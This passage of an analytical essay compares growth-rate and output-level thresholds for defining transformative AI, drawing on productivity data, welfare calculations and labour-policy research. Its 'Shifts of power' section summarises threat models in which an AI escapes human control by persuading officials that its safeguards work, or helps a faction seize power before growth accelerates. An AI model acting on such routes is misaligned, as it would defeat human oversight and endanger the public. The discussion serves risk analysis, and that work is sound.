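| Jones, May 2026: computing everywhere | The same, revised | 13% in 2040, then higher | 3.2 in 2040, 23.5 in about 2050 | Before 2050 | About 2039 |
| Bayesian Investor, July 2026 | Robots match people at general labour by about 2030 | At least 30% by 2040 | Not given | By 2040 | About 2037 if growth rises steadily |

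The type of threshold most clearly changes the classification of Korinek's 2024 scenario, which never reaches 30% growth but triples output within eight years. The computing simulations eventually meet both thresholds, so the choice only shifts the date by about a decade. Whether the survey's rapid scenario qualifies depends on the deadline. A level threshold with no deadline would count the economists' median forecast as transformative, though only near the end of the century.

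The extreme scenario for 2030, by contrast, passes the test based on TFP growth even though GDP is only a third above its baseline. Economists expect a larger gain by 2050, to 1.5 times baseline, from growth of only about 3.5%. The gains estimated by Acemoglu, the OECD, and Aghion and Bunel are too small to meet a threshold of either 30% growth or a threefold rise in output.

### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

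US output grew 2.2% in 2025 while employment grew only 0.1%, so output per worker rose about 2%. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, finds little evidence that AI caused the increase. Output has grown at least two points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

In March 2026 the consultancy Capital Economics reported that US productivity grew faster in 2025 than first estimated, because revised payroll figures showed that employers had added fewer workers. The same output divided by fewer workers gives higher productivity, whether or not any of them used AI.

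The strongest evidence that AI is affecting productivity comes from the technology industry. In a Fortune article by Jason Ma, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics points out that the industry's output rose in the third quarter while its employment fell. He concludes that AI is contributing a lot to productivity growth, but accepts that firms probably made earlier job cuts because they had hired too many people during the pandemic. In June 2026, Capital Economics was more cautious, saying that AI's effects so far came mainly from spending on infrastructure and that efficiency gains would arrive gradually.

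AI's effect on productivity should still be very small if Korinek and colleagues' starting figures are right. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of the economy's work, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. With the productivity gains they assume, TFP would be only about 0.3% higher than without AI, which adds less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over the two years since 2024. Quarterly productivity growth has typically varied by almost 4 percentage points, so we can't tell from the official figures for 2025 and 2026 whether AI has had an effect of this size.

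The figures rule out a large acceleration so far, such as the one that begins in 2020 in Jones and Tonetti's computing simulation, but they are very weak evidence about the rest of the decade. The three scenarios for 2030 stay close together until the end of 2027, so data for 2028 and 2029 would be the first that could clearly separate the extreme scenario from the other two.

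## Which kind of threshold better marks a transformation?

For most purposes, a threshold that requires the economy to reach a minimum multiple of its starting output within a set number of years works better than a pure rate or level threshold. A rate threshold alone would count booms that soon end, while a level threshold alone would count changes so slow that people living through them might never notice. However, any measure of output is a poor way to judge whether people are losing control over AI.

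### The case for a rate

The usual argument for a growth-rate threshold compares transformative AI with the Industrial Revolution, which Trammell and Korinek describe as a permanent rise in world growth from near zero to more than 2% a year. If transformative AI has to have a similar effect, it should change the growth rate too. But the higher rate mattered because it lasted. If growth had risen from 0.2% to 2% and fallen back after five years, people would have ended up about 9% richer than if it had stayed at 0.2%, which is probably too small a gain for historians to treat as a distinct event.

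Growth rates are also easier to observe. Anyone can compare this year's output with last year's, whereas an output multiple requires estimating what output would have been without AI, and that estimate becomes less accurate over time. But the error is tolerable for large thresholds, and a rate threshold still faces the harder problem that growth might have slowed without AI.

A growth-rate threshold can also give earlier notice. If growth jumps from 2% to 30%, a 30% threshold is met within a year, while output takes about four and a half years to reach three times its baseline. But if growth climbs steadily from 2% to 30% over more than about nine years, output reaches three times its baseline before growth reaches 30%. One year of fast growth also doesn't show whether the next year's growth will be fast.

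The best argument for a rate threshold is that rapid growth would leave people little time to adapt. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debate whether AI that does most human work would bring explosive growth. Clancy, an economist, calculates that ten years of 20% growth would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade, and notes that 90 years was once enough to go from covered wagons to rocket ships. Courts, schools and pension systems would have about a ninth of the usual time to adjust. Output would end up about five times its baseline, but a level threshold without a deadline would be met equally by a century of slightly faster growth that reaches the same multiple.

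### The case for a level

People care about growth mainly because of what it lets them have, and an output level measures that more directly. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, argues that AI could revolutionise the world without explosive growth, and that merely doubling productivity would be groundbreaking. He doesn't give a date or a baseline for the doubling. The claim means little without a baseline, because productivity growing at 2% a year doubles every 35 years anyway.

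Output-level thresholds also count changes that are vast but slow. Clancy gives AI a 10–20% chance of causing explosive growth, compared with Besiroglu's 65%, yet he agrees that AI would be transformative. His precedents are electricity, industrial chemistry and computers, which transformed material life without visibly changing the growth rate. Besiroglu replies that those technologies didn't replace human labour, so they couldn't speed up growth as AI might. That explains why growth stayed steady, but the changes were still vast.

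Charles Jones made a similar point in May 2026, saying that changes could eventually have large effects even if they took 30 years instead of 5. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Thirty years is still short enough to identify what raised output. Over centuries, a level threshold with no deadline means little, because almost any lasting increase in growth eventually passes it. Raising annual growth from 2% to 2.1% would triple output relative to the baseline in about 1,100 years, and by then nobody could say what the world would have been like otherwise.

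Output-level thresholds have the smaller advantage that brief spikes in growth are less likely to pass them. A two-year boom can pass a 30% growth threshold without raising total output much, but an oil boom like Guyana's passes both kinds of threshold.

### What each is worth to people

Suppose people could have either a permanent rise in consumption growth from 2% to 20% a year, or an immediate one-time jump in consumption with growth staying at 2%. The size of the jump they would like just as well as the faster growth depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value to them.

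Let δ be impatience, here 2% a year, c consumption today, and g its growth rate. The value of the whole future is

V = ∫ e^(−δt) × u(c × e^(gt)) dt

where t runs from today onwards and u is the value people get from a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same value, u is the logarithm of consumption, and the integral comes to

V = ln(c) ÷ δ + g ÷ δ²

Raising the growth rate g from 0.02 to 0.20 adds 0.18 ÷ 0.0004, or 450. An immediate jump in output by a factor of M adds ln(M) ÷ 0.02. The two gains are equal when ln(M) is 9, so M is about 8,100.

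Now suppose value levels off faster, with η = 2, where η is the same parameter as in the interest-rate formula. Then u is ū − 1/c, where ū is a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. Each doubling closes half the remaining distance to the ceiling, so it adds half as much as the doubling before. The integral is now

V = ū ÷ δ − 1 ÷ [c × (δ + g)]

If growth stays at 2%, a jump by a factor of M is as valuable as raising growth to 20% when M × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02 + 0.20, which gives M = 5.5. The same change in growth is therefore worth either an 8,100-fold or a 5.5-fold jump, depending on one assumption about preferences.

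The same method works for changes that don't last, and for gains that take time to arrive:

| Change | Immediate jump of equal value, logarithmic | Immediate jump of equal value, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% growth for 5 years, then 2% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 20% growth for 10 years, then 2% | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 20% growth for 20 years, then 2% | 19 | 5.2 |
| 20% growth for 50 years, then 2% | About 300 | 5.5 |
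| 20% growth for good | About 8,100 | 5.5 |
| Tenfold gain spread over 5 years | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| Tenfold gain spread over 30 years | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Tenfold gain spread over 100 years | 2.7 | 1.6 |

With logarithmic utility, it matters a great deal whether fast growth lasts. But most of the 8,100-fold figure comes from growth more than 50 years away, and at 20% a year the economy would by then have passed the 5,000-fold limit that sunlight sets at present energy efficiency. With η = 2, nearly all the value comes from the first twenty years of growth, so it hardly matters whether growth then returns to normal. An immediate tripling of consumption would provide two thirds of the value that unlimited consumption could add.

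If value levels off this fast, a threshold of three to ten times the baseline is a sensible mark of a transformation in welfare, and requiring permanently faster growth adds almost nothing. But the gain has to come reasonably soon. Jones is right that a tenfold gain over 30 years is still large, but with η = 2 and measured by the equivalent jump, it is worth less than half as much as the same gain over five years.

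In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) uses both kinds of utility to ask what risk of human extinction would be worth taking for AI's benefits. In the 2023 working paper, he discounts the future at an effective 2% a year, half of it for the chance of dying. With nearly logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable risk is 35% if AI brings lasting growth of 10%, and 93% if it makes consumption infinite at once. With η = 2, the two figures are 4.9% and 7.1%. Infinite consumption adds so little when η = 2 because Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, which implies that the average American already has six sevenths of the maximum possible utility from consumption.

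Jones finds the logarithmic answer unappealing, since it would justify accepting almost any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Much of economics uses an η above 1. The bond-market evidence described earlier suggests a lower value, about a half, because interest rates respond only weakly to expected growth. Taken literally, an η of a half would give lasting growth of 20% infinite value. But many other things affect interest rates, so this is weak evidence about how much people enjoy being rich.

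Trammell raises a different objection in an interview with Epoch AI. He imagines an economy whose only good is horses. More horses make people better off only up to a limit, and even at that limit they are worse off than a middle-class American today. New goods raised the limit. If AI mostly produces more of what people already have, its value will level off quickly, but if it invents things that people want far more, it might not.

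Some of the largest gains from AI might not be in consumption. In Jones's model, with η = 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. An AI that doubled life expectancy but left output per person unchanged would not meet any threshold discussed so far. Jones also notes that people work less as they get richer, which he considers a good thing, but leisure doesn't count as output either.

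### Labour and tax policy

For workers, speed matters more than the final level, but growth in total output is the wrong measure of that speed. In the example from Levy Yeyati described earlier, faster adoption more than triples the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force, while growth would peak at only about 6%. A government that waited for 30% growth would therefore never respond to the displacement.

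Levy Yeyati's historical comparison is Henry Ford's Highland Park factory, which Ford reorganised around the moving assembly line in 1913–14. Within eighteen months output per worker tripled, and annual staff turnover reached 370%. Ford responded by more than doubling wages. A single factory could draw workers from elsewhere this way, but a whole economy couldn't.

Workers also adjust far more slowly than a 30% threshold suggests. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate that only 2.7% of US workers in routine jobs moved out of them each year as automation spread. At that rate, about half would still be in those jobs after 26 years. Their incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000. In the paper's model, these losses justify a tax of 7.5–10% on automation technology in the first decade, falling to 1% by 2020 at the earliest, even though automation eventually makes everyone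 better off.

This only partly supports going slower. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slowing technical progress itself, because that directly reduces output, whereas a small temporary tax reduces output only slightly and raises money to share. Levy Yeyati thinks firms adopt AI too fast, but in his model the best speed rises with the capacity to retrain people. On both accounts, the useful threshold for labour policy is the number of people who lose their work each year relative to the number who can find new work.

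Governments setting tax policy need to know both the level of output and labour's share of income. Jones observes that if AI changed everything, GDP would also be enormous, so there would be plenty to redistribute. Whether governments need to redistribute it depends on wages. If output reached three times its baseline while labour's share fell from two thirds to one fifth, total pay would be 10% lower than without AI, and a government that relied on taxing wages would lose revenue.

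In the model of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the effects on growth and inequality depend on whether human thinking remains essential to production. If it does, inequality rises at first and then declines towards its old level. If it doesn't, growth probably accelerates and inequality necessarily increases. Trammell and Korinek also expect labour's share to fall towards zero once machines replace workers well enough. For tax purposes, their definition, based on how well capital replaces labour, is probably more useful than any output threshold.

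### Shifts of power

Economic size is an even worse guide to power. Trammell and Korinek remark that the cost of the Manhattan Project is a poor measure of the atomic bomb's importance. They were warning against judging AI by research budgets, but GDP has the same weakness, since the bomb changed relations between states without noticeably changing output.

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, turns this into an objection to all definitions based on output. He argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, is what matters for AI safety. More capable AI causes both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different abilities, and each follows those abilities after its own delay, so there is no good reason to expect them to arrive together.

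He describes several ways humans could lose control before economic growth speeds up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but one copy might be enough to guide a political faction to power. Speeding up the world economy requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which could take years, while an AI trying to escape human control might only have to persuade officials that its safeguards work. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, so the technology never reaches the market.

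Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world growth picked up only around 1850. For many conquered peoples, the decisive change came long before the world economy would have crossed either kind of threshold.

Kokotajlo allows that the point of no return could come years after growth speeds up rather than before. He describes his arguments as inconclusive, but they are enough to show that the two dates can differ widely. One reply is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so some acceleration should come before any disaster. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might already have the few abilities it needs to take control.

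The bottleneck argument supports him. Bottlenecks delay AI's benefits, but Jones points out that damaging a single link in a chain can cause great harm. Someone with an AI that excels at software could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory while a lack of robots still held back the rest of the economy. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds an extreme version of this view. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as expecting growth of about 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds.

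Regulation could also keep AI's abilities from translating into output. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes a scenario in which governments keep AI out of fields like housing and medicine, so very strong systems exist without making everybody rich. One wording of Cotra's definition, which Kokotajlo quotes, partly addresses this by using the growth AI would cause if people used it wherever it was profitable, which removes the delay from slow adoption. But nobody can observe this hypothetical growth, and the definition still misses a dangerously capable system that is too expensive to use profitably.

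Kokotajlo prefers an imprecise definition that captures what matters to a precise one that doesn't. He suggests the market value of leading AI projects as a better proxy than world output, and later agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is also better, since growth should accelerate there first. Davidson, who popularised the 30% figure, has used a measure that doesn't involve GDP. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* focuses on the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could do all of them. This would give people worried about losing control of AI a measure to watch before output changes, though tests of ability are harder to agree on than national accounts.

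### A minimum size and a deadline

Some definitions already combine speed with size. Besiroglu defines explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's growth rate, lasting at least a decade. A decade of growth at 20% a year would guarantee output of about five times its baseline. But the definition excludes some larger and faster changes. If growth ran at 60% a year for five years and then returned to 2%, output would be more than nine times its baseline, but the change wouldn't qualify because the fast growth lasted less than a decade.

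Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of how fast AI takes off, rather than whether it is transformative. He defines a takeoff as "slow" if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. According to AI Impacts, jumps in pace like the one that would fail this test are very rare in history. World output appears to have doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

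*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that GDP could jump even if AI improves gradually, because AI starts as such a small part of the economy. A reply to that essay considers a case where AI can substitute perfectly for people and its output triples every year. If human output is 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI's output grows from 1 to 3, raising the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI's output grew from almost nothing to 1, so with a little ordinary growth the total had already doubled, and this counts as slow under Christiano's test.

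If AI's output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, and no four-year doubling would come before it. The test therefore measures how abruptly growth accelerates, and an economy that ended up 10 or 1,000 times as rich could pass or fail it.

A more direct test would require output to reach three times its baseline within ten years, starting from any date. This takes average growth of about 14% a year. The baseline only has to extend ten years, so baselines based on the two earlier estimates of past US growth would differ by only about 2% at the end, compared with 13% after 60 years. A deadline of 70 years, roughly a lifetime, would make the test less demanding.

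| What happens to growth | 30% in any year | Threefold, no deadline | Threefold within 70 years | Threefold within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for two years, then 2% | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 28% for five years, then 2% | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 20% for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 4.4% for a century | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 4% for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
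| 2.1% for good | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The right deadline depends on the purpose. Ten years suits a government that wants to know whether its institutions can keep up. It would exclude the Industrial Revolution, though, since even if growth had accelerated overnight, output would have taken 62 years to reach three times its baseline. A definition that includes that event, or South Korea's rise, needs a deadline closer to a lifetime. Welfare gives some reason to prefer the shorter deadline. With η = 2, a threefold gain that takes ten years is worth as much as an immediate 2.3-fold gain, while one that takes 70 years is worth only as much as an immediate 1.4-fold gain.

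A ten-year test could still count a boom that later collapses. To guard against this, forecasters could also require that, ten years after output first reaches three times its baseline, it is at least that high. They would date the transformation from the year output first reached that level, but they could not settle a bet on it until a decade later.
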